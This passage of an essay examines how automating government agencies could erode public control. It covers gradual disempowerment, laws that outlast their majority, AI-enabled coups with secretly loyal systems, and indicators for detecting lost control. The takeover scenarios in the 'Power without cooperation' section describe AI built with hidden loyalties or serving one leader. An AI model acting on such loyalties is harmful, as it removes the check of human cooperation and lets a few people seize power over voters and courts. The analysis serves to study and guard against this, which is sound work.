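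Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the feedback loops in gradual disempowerment only ever make things worse, as though people would do nothing while their influence disappeared. Disruptive technologies have provoked organised resistance before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control of how companies use AI.

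This is a good reason to doubt that the decline will be smooth and worldwide, but a weaker reason to expect that people will win. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he thinks AI may bring serious social conflict. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need will shrink, resistance would have to succeed while governments and companies still depend on people's work.

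### Algorithms as more faithful servants

Coglianese argues that people can keep control and that automation could even increase it. Legislatures have always struggled to make thousands of officials carry out a statute as written, because some officials are lazy, some have their own views, and a few take bribes. He cites a study in which the fifteen busiest judges in one office that hears disability claims had approval rates ranging from below 10 percent to above 90 percent. Congress did not choose that difference, and a claimant's income should not depend on which judge she gets. A single program would apply the same standard to everyone.

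He attaches two conditions to this claim. The people who design a system must answer to the public, and the system's goals must fit the statute rather than serve the designers' own interests. If both hold, he argues, the algorithm itself cannot become corrupt or fall under an industry's influence.

The conditions matter most, because automation changes who is worth corrupting. A company that bribes one of 1,000 inspectors might escape one inspection in 1,000. If it influences the person who sets the threshold, it could escape all of them. Fewer people are easier to supervise, provided that somebody outside the agency can see what they do, but each failure of supervision is much more serious.

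Cuéllar and Huq give the strongest general reason to think that human judgement survives automation, which is that it moves to the design stage. They see advantages in this, because legislators could settle questions they now leave to agencies and so prevent an agency from quietly pursuing its own aims. They also suggest a federal agency that would buy, test and audit automated tools and receive complaints from the public, which would at least make the designers easier to find.

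People can exercise judgement when designing a system without anyone answering for its results, even if the designer can be identified. Cuéllar and Huq want particular people to answer for the government's use of force, at the risk of losing their income or reputation. A benefits official who wrongly cuts off a claimant may have to face her at a hearing. A system's designer does not decide the particular case, and may have moved to another company before the first claimant loses anything.

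Coglianese accepts that an automated state could also lose empathy. He would not give people a right to a human decision, since humans decide inconsistently, but he suggests that courts might develop a right to human empathy. Officials freed from paperwork could spend more time listening to claimants. This would be valuable to someone who has just lost her benefits, but it would give her no control over the result if the official who listens has no power to change it.

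### Laws that outlast their majority

Moving judgement to the design stage also means making it earlier. An American legislature cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws, but later legislatures also have easier ways than repeal to influence policy. They can cut an agency's budget, put pressure on its head, or let an old law lose force. With inflation at 3 percent, a fine fixed at $10,000 loses half its value in about 23 years, so a later majority that dislikes the fine can weaken it by doing nothing.

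A law that updates itself stays effective until somebody repeals it, and the agency may no longer have an official who can choose to apply it differently. Cuéllar and Huq see a democratic case for this, because voters pay most attention when a legislature passes a law and can judge their representatives better if the law then does what those representatives chose. But such a law also gives a defeated majority the lasting influence that Cuéllar and Huq warn about.

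The effect grows with the number of such laws. If a new majority inherits 50 self-updating laws that it opposes and can repeal five a year, the last of them will survive for ten years. The president can also veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. A fixed expiry date would reverse the advantage, because the old coalition's supporters would have to win a new vote to keep each law. Legislatures that used expiry dates widely would need time to examine every law up for renewal, or they would renew laws without reading them.

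### Power without cooperation

A system that perfectly obeys its operators satisfies every condition of the 2017 argument. It doesn't choose its own goal, and the person in charge can change its instructions or switch it off. If that person is a president who wants to stay in office illegally, the same features make the system more dangerous.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that anyone who seizes power has so far needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and civil servants. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove that obstacle. They particularly worry that officials might make systems loyal to one leader, that somebody might build in a secret loyalty, or that a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems. Their analysis is a forecast about AI far more capable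 than a program that scores benefit claims.

The same mechanism could work on a smaller scale in an ordinary agency. Suppose a minister wants the tax authority to audit the opposition's donors, and each person he needs has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. If he needs 200 auditors, the plan has about a 98 percent chance of becoming public. If he needs only three people to change the audit software, the chance falls to about 6 percent. Real officials do not decide independently, and many have obeyed worse orders, but a minister who needs fewer people has fewer chances of meeting one who objects.

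Software may also make abuse easier to prove, because a program can record every change to its instructions. The record helps only if the minister cannot delete it and somebody outside his control reads it. An agency could require two officials from different institutions to approve any change in how it selects people for audit. It could also publish the selection rules, though tax cheats could then use them to avoid audits.

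Davidson and his co-authors would also have AI systems refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Such refusals would replace some of the protection that disobedient officials now provide. But they would conflict with the claim in the 2017 argument that officials can always override the machine, and somebody would have to decide which orders the systems should refuse. If the president's own staff decided, the safeguard would provide very little protection. Control by officials differs from control by the public, and the technical limits of learning systems do not protect the courts or the voters from an official who specifies a system for his own ends.

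### What to watch for

Gradual loss of control would be hard to recognise as it happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk that does not come from one system or lead to one defining event. Evidence of it would therefore have to come from trends across many agencies.

| What to measure | Expected if people keep control | Expected if they are losing it |
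|---|---|---|
| Reversals of automation | Agencies withdraw bad systems soon after finding faults. | Agencies keep bad systems because they cannot manage without them. |
| Staffing | Enough officials still decide some cases unaided. | Most remaining officials have only ever worked with the software. |
| Time to restore manual work | Weeks or months | Years, or nobody knows |
| Effect of elections | New governments change what the systems do. | Results stay much the same whoever wins. |

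Reversals do happen. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model, a court stopped the Arkansas system, and Cuéllar and Huq point out that the Los Angeles police gave up crime-prediction software in April 2020. But when Calo and Citron wrote, officials in New York were still using the algorithm that had failed in Arkansas. The number of reversals also means little unless we know how many systems should be reversed. For example, ten a year would be reassuring if agencies had 12 bad systems but alarming if they had 100.

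Staff numbers can also mislead. An agency may shrink because politicians cut its budget, not because software took over its work, and a large staff may include nobody who could decide a claim without software. Counting the officials who have decided cases without the software in the past year would be more useful.

The time needed to restore manual work depends heavily on how many such officials remain. The benefits agency needs 455 of them to decide a million claims a year by hand. If each experienced official can train two newcomers every six months, and those newcomers can then train others, an agency starting with 50 officials would have 450 after a year. Starting with five, it would have only 405 after two years. With none, it would have to find teachers elsewhere, and other agencies might have let theirs go too. A legislature could test these estimates by making each agency decide a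 random sample of claims by hand for one week a year, and publishing how many it completed and how many it got right.

Elections are the most direct but slowest test of whether the public still has influence. If Jedlička is right that countries will automate at different speeds, researchers could check whether policy changes less in countries that rely more on automated systems when voters change the government. A difference would not prove that automation was the cause, because weak democracies might also automate faster. The evidence would be more convincing if a country's policies had followed its elections closely before its agencies automated and stopped doing so afterwards.
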